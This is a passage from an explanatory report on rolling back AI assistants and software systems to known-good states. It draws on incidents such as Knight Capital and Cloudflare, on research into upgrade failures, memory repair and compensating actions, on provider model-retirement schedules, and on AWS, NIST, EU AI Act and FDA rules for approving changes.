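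Those seven servers had presumably run the old code safely for years because no incoming order set the flag. Knight restored the old program when it removed the new code, but incoming orders still set the flag. To restore the earlier conditions, it would also have had to stop accepting orders for the new programme, or at least stop setting the flag. The SEC doesn't give the time of the removal or say how much of the loss followed it, so the cost of the attempted rollback can't be determined from the SEC's order.

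Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The company also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the losses without a rollback. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

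### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025 and recovered by restoring a single file. Its bot-detection service uses a machine-learning model to score whether each request comes from a person or a program (Cloudflare, 2025). A feature file lists the model's inputs. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

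At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions. The query had always returned columns from one database, but now it also returned columns from an underlying one. The duplicates took the feature file past a limit of 200 features, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed when it read the file.

The engineers were updating the database machines gradually, so the network got a good or a bad file depending on which machine ran the query. Websites recovered and then failed again. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time.

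At 13:05 they moved two services to an earlier version of the traffic software. This reduced the harm but replaced an obvious failure with a less obvious one. The earlier version read the same faulty file and, instead of crashing, gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real visitors too.

By 13:37 the staff had identified the file as the trigger and were working to restore its last-known-good version. At 14:24 they stopped the system from generating and distributing new files, and a test showed that the service recovered with the old version. They then put that version into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the traffic software. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. A backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for a while. The last services recovered at 17:06.

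If the staff had inserted the good file while the query was still running, a bad file could have replaced it within five minutes. The shop could have the same problem. Suppose a nightly job rebuilds the index from the policy documents, and a lawyer has accidentally deleted the 30-day rule from one of them. Restoring Monday's index on Tuesday afternoon would fix the assistant only until the next rebuild. The nightly program that compares the prompt with the manifest could also undo a repair. If the staff restore an old prompt but forget to update the manifest, the program will treat the restored prompt as drift and reinstall the faulty one.

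### When old and new versions meet

Microsoft had a related failure on 29 October 2025, when its traffic service Azure Front Door broke down for eight and a half hours. According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), Microsoft had applied valid customer settings across two versions of its control system, and the result triggered a dormant bug. The company had a staged rollout and a known-good snapshot, but no test that covered both versions at once.

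*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems, most of which store or process data across many machines. The study excluded bugs that would also occur in a fresh installation of the new version. About two-thirds of the failures came from an incompatibility between the old and new versions. Of these, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved messages between machines.

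One example is an upgrade of Mesos, which distributes work across a group of machines. The old version saved its progress without an ID field, and the new version required an ID in every saved file. Each version could read its own files, but the upgrade brought down every worker machine.

Such failures tend to be serious. Zhang and colleagues found that 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. Developers caught only 37% before release, because standard tests run one version at a time. But more than 80% could be reproduced with only two consecutive versions, and existing tests could trigger more than 70% if run during an upgrade. The team built a tool that does this, and it found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems.

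These counts don't show how often upgrades fail, because the team searched specifically for bug reports that mentioned upgrades. An earlier random sample of 198 failures contained only seven of this kind. The study also concerns moves to a newer version. In a rollback, the old version may have to read data written by the new one, which is probably riskier in one respect. Developers can write a new version to read the old version's data, but the old version's developers could not have known what format would come next.

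More recent work suggests that the problem persists in mature software. In *UpFuzz*, Han and colleagues (2026) found 15 previously unknown incompatibilities in the latest stable versions of three storage systems. Six could crash a whole cluster of machines, and four could lose or corrupt data. Han and colleagues attribute a June 2025 Google Cloud outage, which affected 1.4 million users, to the same kind of fault.

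Han and colleagues also describe an older bug in the database Cassandra that shows how narrow the trigger can be. After an upgrade from version 2.2 to 3.0, a request for one row returned two, but only when the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block and someone had deleted its last column. Each version gave the right answer on its own, and a brief test of the two together would almost certainly have passed.

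Upgrades can fail for reasons other than incompatible versions. Dumitraș lists the four most common kinds of upgrade fault as simple procedural mistakes, misunderstood settings, conflicts with surrounding software and loss of access to stored data. Knight made a procedural mistake when it missed a server, and an incompatibility made that mistake expensive.

### Checking an upgrade before it goes live

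A team can look for some of these incompatibilities before it installs a new version. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried this on a simulated robot arm. Its skills of grasping, aligning and placing objects came in separate modules, and each new version of a module went through four checks:

- Interface: can the rest of the system still call the module in the same way?
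- Policy: do the existing safety rules cover everything the new version may do?
- Behaviour: are its success rate, timing, retries and errors close enough to the old version's?
- Recovery: if the new version fails, can the system still stop it safely and return to the old one?

Teams probably neglect recovery most often. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping module that grips 40% harder and skips a check of the object's alignment. The module succeeds more often, and none of its actions breaks a rule. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so skipping it makes the upgrade harder to undo.

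For each skill, the team made six improved versions and eight faulty ones, with two of the faulty versions aimed at each check. The checks accepted all 18 improved versions and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. The six that passed were borderline cases, and later stages caught them, either by running the new version alongside the old one without letting it control the arm or by monitoring it after activation.

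The team compared three ways of handling six rounds of upgrades. Installing every new version at once gave a final task success rate of 72.9%, but 60% of activations in the last round were unsafe. With the checks and later stages, no activation was unsafe and the success rate was 67.4%. With no upgrades, it was 65.5%. The paper describes the first two success rates as comparable, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Based on the measured rates, though, the safer process kept only about a quarter of the improvement gained by installing every version at once.

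The researchers activated upgrades and then disturbed the simulated arm with sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar object positions. Rollback restored a safe, working state in only 79.6% of attempts (the abstract gives 79.8%). These were easy conditions for a rollback, because the system only had to replace one module while its central decision-making stayed fixed. The simulator could also restore physical positions instantly, whereas a real arm might be holding something at the time.

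Without the recovery check, 58.3% of rollbacks would have succeeded, though the researchers calculated this figure from existing logs and did not run that version of the experiment in full. This result suggests that teams should judge how reversible an upgrade is before installing it.

The faults are the main limitation. The team designed each one to violate a particular check, so the 75% detection rate shows how well the checks find the kinds of fault their designers had in mind. Faults that arise by accident may not fit any of the four categories, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. The checks can also be too strict. In a further experiment they caught every faulty version but apparently rejected more than half of the good ones. (The paper labels that figure a false-accept rate but discusses it as rejections.)

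### Everything at once or one component

A full rollback returns the shop to a combination it has tested as a whole, and the staff can do it without knowing what caused the fault. If four recent changes are equally likely to be responsible, reverting one has only a one-in-four chance of removing the fault. Reverting all four should remove it, provided the old versions are still available and nothing outside the configuration has changed. But the shop also loses every good change made since, which might include a security fix. A full rollback can also be slow: OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

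Reverting one component is safer when the staff know that it contains the fault and its old version has already worked with the current versions of everything coupled to it. Cloudflare met both conditions when it restored its old feature file. The old file had worked with the same traffic software that morning, and the staff tested it again before sending it to the whole network. Knight met neither condition when it removed its new code. That code was not at fault on the seven servers, and the old code had never received orders with the reused flag.

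Rolling back a single component is safer when done quickly, because the other components have had less time to change. paddo reports that the payments company Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in one year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases when they failed checks. Suppose the assistant's other four components each change about once a month, at random times. The chance that none of them has changed is about 88% one day after a prompt release, 39% after a week and 15% after two weeks. Rolling back the prompt is therefore fairly safe on the first day but likely to create an untested combination after two weeks.

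If the faulty component is coupled to others that have changed, the staff can revert them all together, as in the recovery line for prompt 14. This keeps unrelated changes, but the result still needs a test. If there is no time to test, it is better to go back to the last complete combination, unless it lacks a fix that the shop can't do without.

Even a full rollback can pass through mixed configurations. Suppose a service that gives a million answers a day is returning from the new model and filter to the old pair. With the miss rates from the earlier example, unsafe answers that get past the filter make up at most 0.05% of all answers under either complete pair. That share rises to 0.30% if engineers replace the model first, or 0.20% if they replace the filter first, until they replace the other component. A ten-minute gap between the two replacements would let through about 21 unsafe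 answers in the first case and 14 in the second, compared with three or four for the old pair. Engineers can avoid the gap by starting a complete copy of the old system alongside the new one and moving all new requests to it at once.

Requests already in progress need separate treatment. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested a tool that lets a model create code repositories on GitHub. If a request doesn't specify whether the repository should be private, version 1.4 of the tool makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. A model that has read version 1.4's description can therefore correctly omit the setting when requesting a private repository. In one test, they held such requests while rolling the tool back to version 1.3. Every held request then meant a public repository, even though its text was unchanged.

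The shop could have the same problem with refunds awaiting staff approval. Suppose tool 6.0 sends money to the original payment method by default, while tool 5.2 sends it to a bank card. After a rollback, a refund that the assistant meant to send to a gift voucher would go to a card instead. Kim and Kang propose recording which tool version each request was meant for, and letting another version carry it out only if the effect would be the same. In a small comparison, their method completed the three requests that stayed private and blocked the three that would have become public. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six. A simpler option for the shop would be to finish or cancel all pending refunds before it switches.

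Some preparation makes either kind of rollback safer. When teams change a database, paddo advises them to add the new structure before removing the old one, and to keep both working long enough to change their minds. The payments team could similarly have had the refund tool accept calls to both "issue_refund" and "refunds.create" for a month, which would have removed the coupling that broke the old prompt. It should also avoid giving an old name a new meaning, which Knight did with its flag.

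*OpenAgenet* (2026), which proposes an infrastructure for connecting AI agents, lists checks for operators to make before an upgrade. They record the software version, its hash, the configuration and the state of the database, then confirm that the backup is readable and the old version is still available. If an upgrade converts data irreversibly, they must stop new data from coming in before attempting recovery, because restoring the old program is not enough.

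## What does a rollback leave behind, and can a good state go out of date?

Suppose the shop returns all five of the assistant's components to a combination that it has tested as a whole. Whatever the faulty version wrote, sent or paid while it was running is still there:

| What survives | Example | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note that kettles have a two-year refund period | Delete it, or restore an earlier copy of the memory |
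| Cached answers | A stored reply promising two years | Empty the cache |
| Records | A year-old order marked as returned | Correct the order |
| Messages | An email telling a customer about the two years | Send a correction |
| Payments | £40 on a customer's card | Ask for it back, or accept the loss |

The cache is easy to deal with once someone remembers it. Memory is more troublesome because it can cause new wrong refunds after the rollback.

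### One wrong rule in the assistant's memory

Take the fault in which a new prompt told the assistant to apply the longest period in the policy passages, and a refreshed index contained manufacturers' two-year guarantees. Suppose the assistant also saves notes on its conversations and searches them before it answers.

1. On Monday, the assistant refunds a kettle bought a year ago and saves a note that kettles have a two-year refund period.
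2. That night, a program has the model condense the day's notes into general lessons. One lesson is that the shop refunds faulty kettles for two years.
3. On Tuesday morning, the staff restore the old prompt and index.
4. On Tuesday afternoon, another customer asks about a year-old kettle. The assistant finds the lesson in its memory, pays the refund and saves a new note.

If every note records which version wrote it, the staff can delete everything the faulty version wrote. But they will miss Tuesday's note, because the restored version wrote it. To find that one, they also need a record of which notes the assistant had read before writing it. Restoring Sunday's copy of the memory would remove all the wrong notes, but also everything correct that customers had told the assistant since Sunday, such as a new delivery address.

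Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* that "fault removal is not state recovery". Their software records the links between an agent's memories, claims, tool calls and answers. Given a memory known to be faulty, the software follows these links to everything that may depend on that memory. It keeps any item that is also supported by an unaffected source, deletes the faulty memory, and reruns only the steps needed for the latest answer.

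They tested this on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with one to three faulty memories. After each successful repair, they asked the last question again in a fresh session that used the repaired memory. Converted from percentages to cases, the results were:

| Repair | Correct at once | Still correct when asked again | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 51 | 29 | 4.1 |
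| Empty the whole memory | 61 | 49 | 4.0 |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 116 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, rerun selected steps | 128 | 94 | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, rerun most steps | 126 | 117 | 24.0 |

The selective method corrected the most answers immediately, the result Wang and colleagues emphasise, but fewer of its repairs lasted than when a language model chose what to repair. Rerunning most of the steps gave the most lasting repairs, but took about four times as many model calls as the selective method. The shop should probably pay for those calls, since a wrong rule costs £40 each time it comes back.

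The check for unaffected sources is lenient, since a single one is enough to keep an item even if it supports only part of it. A note reading "kettles two years, delivery charges never" could pass because the policy confirms the part about delivery. In the tests, 141 of 143 memories derived from earlier ones passed the check. Wang and colleagues also told every method which memories were faulty, whereas the shop's staff would have to find them.

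### Undoing what the assistant did

Restoring an old copy of the order database would be worse than restoring an old memory. Monday's refunds would disappear from the records while the money stayed on customers' cards, so the assistant might issue them again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several recent works in which restoring a saved state can repeat outside actions, unless the software has logged which ones it carried out.

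*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is undoing the action must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. A paid refund fails the third condition as soon as the customer sees the money, and it usually fails the second too.

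They also show that restoring a file exactly can do harm. When someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the changes kept a later edit to a different paragraph but could not resolve overlapping edits.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible in a draft classification. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the classifications, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 matched the draft labels, and 67 of the rest moved to a less reversible class.

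When software can't restore an earlier state exactly, it can use a compensating action, a new action that offsets an old one. *POLAR* (2026) traces recent work on agents to the Saga pattern of Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), which splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a step that offsets it. If a late step fails, the software runs the paired steps for all the completed steps in reverse order. *POLAR* works out a recovery sequence before an agent acts so that people can inspect it. For a wrong refund, the shop might email a correction, ask for the £40 back and reopen the order. But the customer has still read the first email and may refuse to pay.

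*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds compensation to ordinary agents through software that logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, looks for an alternative, and if neither works, runs the paired compensating actions in reverse order. The paper tests this on a benchmark of simulated customer service, where success could also mean declining a task and leaving nothing half-done. Agents with the software succeeded on 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecoms tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for the same kind of agent without it. SagaLLM, an earlier system that has a language model plan the compensations in advance, did about as well as RAC but was slower on airline and retail tasks.

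In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking was rigged to fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. The new software succeeded in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and the plain agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, each system failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but the failures show that the undo itself can fail.

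If this software can't find a paired action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. An email tool usually can't unsend a message, so the software could report a complete rollback to the shop while customers still had the wrong emails.

In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite rule. Their software rejects any request to an outside service if it can't compensate for that request. It also coordinates the rollback of an agent's local state with that of the database, since restoring a local report but not the database it describes would leave the two inconsistent. Before an agent changes a database, the software copies the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows changed. A rollback puts the old rows back and then restores the agent's own files and running programs.

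In 50 database tasks this added 3% to the total time, but Guo and colleagues did not measure how often a rollback restored the right data. They have built the remote part only for SQL databases. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, but the shop's customers and staff change the order database all day.

Delaying actions that can't be undone is more practical than having the assistant refuse them all, since an assistant that could never send an email or pay a refund would be of little use to the shop. If refunds wait an hour before going out, the staff can cancel any that turn out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that this kind of staging can't help with anything already released.

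People have to deal with the rest. If wrong refunds rise from 2% to 6% for a week, the assistant makes about 80 extra mistakes, few enough for staff to review by hand. They might pay the difference to customers who got too little and let those who got too much keep the money, since pursuing £40 could cost more than it recovers. To find those 80 mistakes, staff need a log that links each payment to the version and notes that led to it. *Always-On Agents* likewise argues that outside actions must stay traceable to the stored records that authorised them.

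### When the provider retires the model

A baseline can also stop being available when a provider switches off a model it uses. The main providers publish how much notice they give. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft documentation from April 2026, Azure keeps generally available versions of OpenAI's models for at least 12 months, and six months longer for existing customers.

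| Model | Announcement | Shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got half the minimum retirement notice that OpenAI states for generally available models. The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms, because Amazon sets its own dates on Bedrock and Google sets its own for the version of Claude it manages.

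Requests to a retired model fail, even if its developer has kept the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of maintaining public access. Preserving the weights makes a later return possible, but it doesn't help a shop that needs to roll back to its old model immediately. If Anthropic did bring the model back, it might run on different chips and software, so the shop would have to test it again.

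OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model shutdown. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can keep using the model as long as it has suitable hardware.

Other parts of a baseline can disappear along with the model. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with their base models. It also set 30 November 2026 as the date for shutting down its evaluation tools and its storage of customers' prompts. A company that kept its only copies there could lose both the approved prompt and the evidence that it worked.

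A single setting can make a known-good state go out of date. The assistant's manifest sets the temperature to 0, but Anthropic removed that setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API, which returns an error for any request that includes it.

### When the old version is no longer acceptable

A baseline may run perfectly and still be wrong to use. Suppose an old release of the refund tool let a customer claim a refund on somebody else's order, and the payments team fixed this in April. Restoring the March baseline would bring the flaw back. The team could add the fix to the old release, but that would create an untested combination.

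A change in the law can also make the tests misleading. Suppose a new law extends the refund period for faulty goods from 30 days to 60. The March baseline still scores 396 out of 400 on the test conversations, because its policy documents and the expected answers both say 30 days. The staff have to correct both before they can rely on the score.

Customers also adapt to new versions. Suppose a newer version accepts a photograph of a broken kettle, so customers throw the kettle away. If the shop then restores a version that requires them to post the kettle back, they can't. The shop would have to honour the newer rule for anyone who had relied on it, whichever version was running.

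Users' reliance on a system is a reason to change it carefully, but it doesn't prove that the system was good. VentureBeat reported on users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. One critic saw the campaign as part of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement.

### Rolling back or fixing forward

Fixing forward means leaving the new version in place and repairing the fault in another release. Undoing the new version first lets staff start from a state they understand. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *STRATUS*, using AI agents that repair simulated cloud services. Their software scores how serious the fault is before and after each attempted repair. If the score gets worse, the software undoes the whole attempt before trying another.

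With GPT-4o, the software solved nine of 13 problems when it undid failed repairs before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing them, and two when it had only one attempt. Compared with retrying alone, undoing also cut the average time per problem from 1,222 seconds to 812. The sample is small, and the software undid its own recent repairs, which is easier than undoing a release that customers have used for a week. Still, the result suggests that repairs made on top of failed repairs seldom work.

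How long each option takes matters as well. Suppose a rollback takes R hours and removes the fault with probability p, while a fix takes F hours and always works. If the staff try the rollback first and start on the fix only if it fails, the fault lasts R + (1 − p)F hours on average. If they go straight to the fix, it lasts F hours. Rolling back first is therefore quicker when

R < pF

A one-hour rollback is worth trying before a 24-hour fix even if it has only a 5% chance of working. One blogger estimates that a typical model rollback takes seven hours (tianpan.co's *Model Rollback Velocity*). By the time a team rolls back, it has often shut down much of the old model's capacity, and the prompt caches, which make repeated inputs cheaper and faster to process, have emptied. If a fix would take eight hours, a seven-hour rollback has to be at least 87.5% likely to work to be worth trying first.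 The post also claims that a team can cut the seven hours to fifteen minutes by paying for spare capacity and warm caches in advance.

The formula leaves out the good changes that a rollback discards and the chance that a rushed fix fails. It also assumes that the same people do the rollback and the fix. If separate teams can work on them at the same time, starting the rollback doesn't delay the fix, and the shop can use whichever is ready first. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o in 2025 when it edited the prompt on Sunday night and began the full rollback on Monday.

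Fixing forward is the better choice when the fault is well understood and the repair is small, such as putting a missing passage back into the index. It may be the only choice when the provider has retired the old model, the old version can't read data the new one wrote, or the old version has a serious security flaw.

The shop's own release system can also undo a rollback. tianpan.co describes an automatic release schedule that handles the rollback like any other deployment and resumes an hour later, which brings the fault back. The staff should pause all scheduled releases until they know what went wrong.

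### When to test an old baseline again

The old version may already contain the fault, so tianpan.co's *The AI Rollback Ritual* recommends running the saved tests on it first, then sending it 10% of requests for 30 minutes before moving the rest. The shop would learn almost nothing from that trial because, at 2,000 refunds a week, it would average less than one refund. The shop has to rely mainly on saved conversations, which it can run before an emergency.

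These events should each prompt a fresh test of any baseline the shop might want to restore:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a retirement or removes a setting | A replacement model with the rest of the baseline |
| The payment company or another outside service changes its interface | A complete refund in a test copy, with no real money |
| The shop's policy or the law changes, or somebody releases a security fix | The baseline with the change added, against corrected expected answers |
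| The assistant fails in a way the tests missed | The failed conversation, on the old baseline as well as the current version |
| The memory or the order database changes format | Whether the old version can read today's data |
| Customers start asking for different things | A sample of recent requests |
| A month passes without any of these | A full restoration in a test copy, followed by the whole evaluation |

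The monthly test is meant to catch changes that nobody announces. If such changes come at random times, a broken baseline will go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. When a baseline fails, the staff should stop calling it known-good until they have repaired and retested it.

The manifest can also include the date of the last successful test and the earliest date a component is due to become unavailable. If the shop gets Claude Opus 4.5 directly from Anthropic, a baseline that includes the model expires on 22 January 2027, however well that baseline performed in December.

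## Who declares a state good, and what do standards and law require?

Somebody has to decide that a baseline is good before the shop's manifest lists it with an expiry date of 22 January. At a small shop, that person might be the engineer who built the release. A company that sells medical software may also need a government agency or an independent assessor to agree.

### A baseline that the team chooses

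Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes advice for companies that run AI agents. Its *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* defines a baseline as a version that the team has explicitly designated as known-good. The previous version doesn't automatically qualify, because the team might have released it only an hour earlier. When something goes wrong, AWS advises staff to restore the baseline instead of undoing the last change. If the shop had designated version 41 as its baseline and not yet promoted a later one, its staff would have known to restore version 41 instead of the faulty version 42.

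AWS recommends that each version carry a description of the change, its author and a link to its evaluation results. It doesn't set a pass mark, so a team could designate a baseline based on 20 test conversations. The advice covers prompts, instructions, tool permissions and limits on what the agent may decide, but doesn't mention versioning the hosted model, the index or the memory. Restoring such a baseline can therefore produce a mixed configuration, for instance if the payments team has since renamed the refund tool.

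AWS also says a team should be able to restore its baseline in under five minutes, rehearse the procedure every quarter, and initially send 5% to 10% of traffic to a new version. It gives no measurements to support these numbers.

Five minutes is realistic for a prompt, and AWS applies the target only to changes of that kind. Restoring a whole model can take much longer, as it did with GPT-4o. Quarterly rehearsals seem too rare for a system that depends on other companies. If breaking changes come at random times, a baseline that has stopped working will go unnoticed for about six and a half weeks on average, compared with two weeks under monthly tests. The traffic share suits large services better than small ones. At 2,000 refunds a week, the new version would handle 100 to 200 in its first week. Even if staff checked them all and found no errors, they could rule out only error rates above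 3% with 100 refunds, or above 1.5% with 200.

AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* ranks companies on five levels. At the third level, a new version needs approval before release, and the team has tested its rollback instructions. At the fifth, software rolls the agent back automatically when a quality score falls below a threshold. Somebody still decides what is good by choosing the threshold in advance. Where scores vary by chance, as the small Llama model's did in Arnob's tests, the software will sometimes roll back a healthy version.

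The steps AWS recommends use products it sells for storing prompts, raising alarms and splitting traffic, so a company that follows the steps closely becomes more dependent on Amazon. The main idea, keeping a known-good state to return to, doesn't depend on those products. Juniper's rescue configuration applies it to routers.

### What NIST asks for

NIST is more specific about approval. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires an organisation to keep a current baseline configuration under change control. The companion guide, SP 800-128, describes a configuration control board, a group with the authority to approve or reject changes. The shop's board could have one person each from payments, marketing and security. It would have a good chance of noticing that a new tool name breaks the prompt, because it would include the people responsible for the tool and the prompt.

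Under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, an organisation should check that its backups are intact before using them, then check the restored systems and confirm that they work normally. It should also use set criteria to declare the end of a recovery, so that the decision depends less on a tired engineer's judgment. For the assistant, matching hashes would show that the files are intact, and the 400 refund conversations would help to show that it works normally.

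These documents are about computer systems in general. NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI, but it has made little progress on systems like the shop's. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned sets of controls, one each for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The latest draft on the project's page, an annotated outline from January 2026, covers only predictive AI, and the page lists no draft for assistants or agents.

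The planned controls are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They should help the shop notice tampering with its prompt, but are less likely to help when an approved, unaltered prompt makes the assistant refund delivery charges.

### Substantial modification in the EU

AWS and NIST let the organisation that runs a system decide whether its state is good. The EU's AI Act takes away part of that decision for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as certain medical devices. A retail assistant that issues refunds is not on the high-risk list. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. For some products, an independent body has to do the assessment.

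A substantially modified system is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under EU product guidance, however, the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

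Because of the word "foresee", providers can either plan for many changes in the first assessment, which takes more work then, or plan for few and face reassessment more often. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

CERRE, a Brussels think tank with regulators and companies among its members, recommends normally keeping routine updates outside the test. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, and this recommendation would suit companies that update their products often. But CERRE also suggests a safeguard against small changes adding up. An authority could periodically compare the system with the version that passed the assessment, instead of with last month's version. If a system wrongly flags 10% of cases and each of five updates adds one percentage point, no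 single update looks substantial, but together they raise the rate by half.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives providers more time to prepare. It postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. *Article 96* of the EU AI Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The draft it published in May 2026 covered only which systems count as high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines on modification had not yet been issued when CERRE wrote in June.

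### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes described in a predetermined change control plan, which the maker can submit with the application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

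FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain:

- **Description of modifications:** what the maker intends to change, and how the changed device should perform.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will develop, test and install each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

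The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The plans are optional, but a maker that has one must follow it. StarFish Medical, a consultancy, explains that a change generally needs a new application if the plan doesn't describe it or the maker can't follow the protocol. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA's 2024 draft on plans for all kinds of device asked makers to limit plans to a few specific modifications that they can test.

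Congress included a rule that partly addresses the problem of small changes adding up. Makers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has since changed under a plan, the new one must be compared with the version from before those changes, so one company's unreviewed updates can't become the standard for another company's product.

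### One new model, two legal tests

Suppose a company sells hospitals an aftercare assistant that reads messages from patients who recently had surgery and flags those a nurse should answer the same day. It uses a hosted model, an index of medical guidance and a tool that books calls. Assume it counts as a medical device in both places and as high-risk in the EU. The example has to be hypothetical because MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

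The model's provider gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model, so the maker tests a replacement. Everything else, including the screen that nurses see, stays the same:

| | Old model | New model | Maker's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Other messages wrongly flagged | 10% | 25% | 15% |

If the hospital gets 1,000 messages a day and 50 are urgent, the old model misses about one urgent message every two days and the new one misses about one every four. But false alarms rise from 95 a day to about 238, and working through them may delay nurses in reaching the urgent patients. An average of the two error rates would be little use here. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA is interested in both kinds of error in tools that decide when patients need care.

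The intended purpose has not changed, so if the first assessment did not foresee a new model, the EU test depends on whether the change affects compliance. CERRE suggests asking whether performance has changed significantly. More than twice as many false alarms would probably count as a significant change, and the maker would then need a new assessment.

In the US, the question is whether a change could significantly affect safety, which the maker would find hard to rule out when replacing a model that judges every message. Without an authorised plan, the maker would probably have to apply to the FDA even if the test results were excellent. In the EU, excellent results might show that compliance was unaffected, so the same swap could need fresh approval only in the US.

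Now suppose the maker's EU assessment had covered replacements that stay within the limits in the table, and the FDA had authorised a plan with the same limits. The new model would still fail, because it flags 25% and the limit is 15%. A model that flagged 12% and met the other limit could go live in the EU and the US without a new assessment or application. By the 3/n rule, the maker would need about 300 urgent test messages without a miss to show that a model meets the 1% limit.

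It is uncertain whether the FDA would authorise such a plan. The pass marks are specific, but "whatever model the provider releases next" is hardly a specific modification. In August 2026 the agency asked for advice on this and related problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. Hall Render notes that changes to models, prompts and retrieval may be hard to specify fully in advance. When the model's developer makes a change, the options range from the device maker recording it in its own files to the FDA authorising it beforehand, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice (RAPS's *GenAI*).

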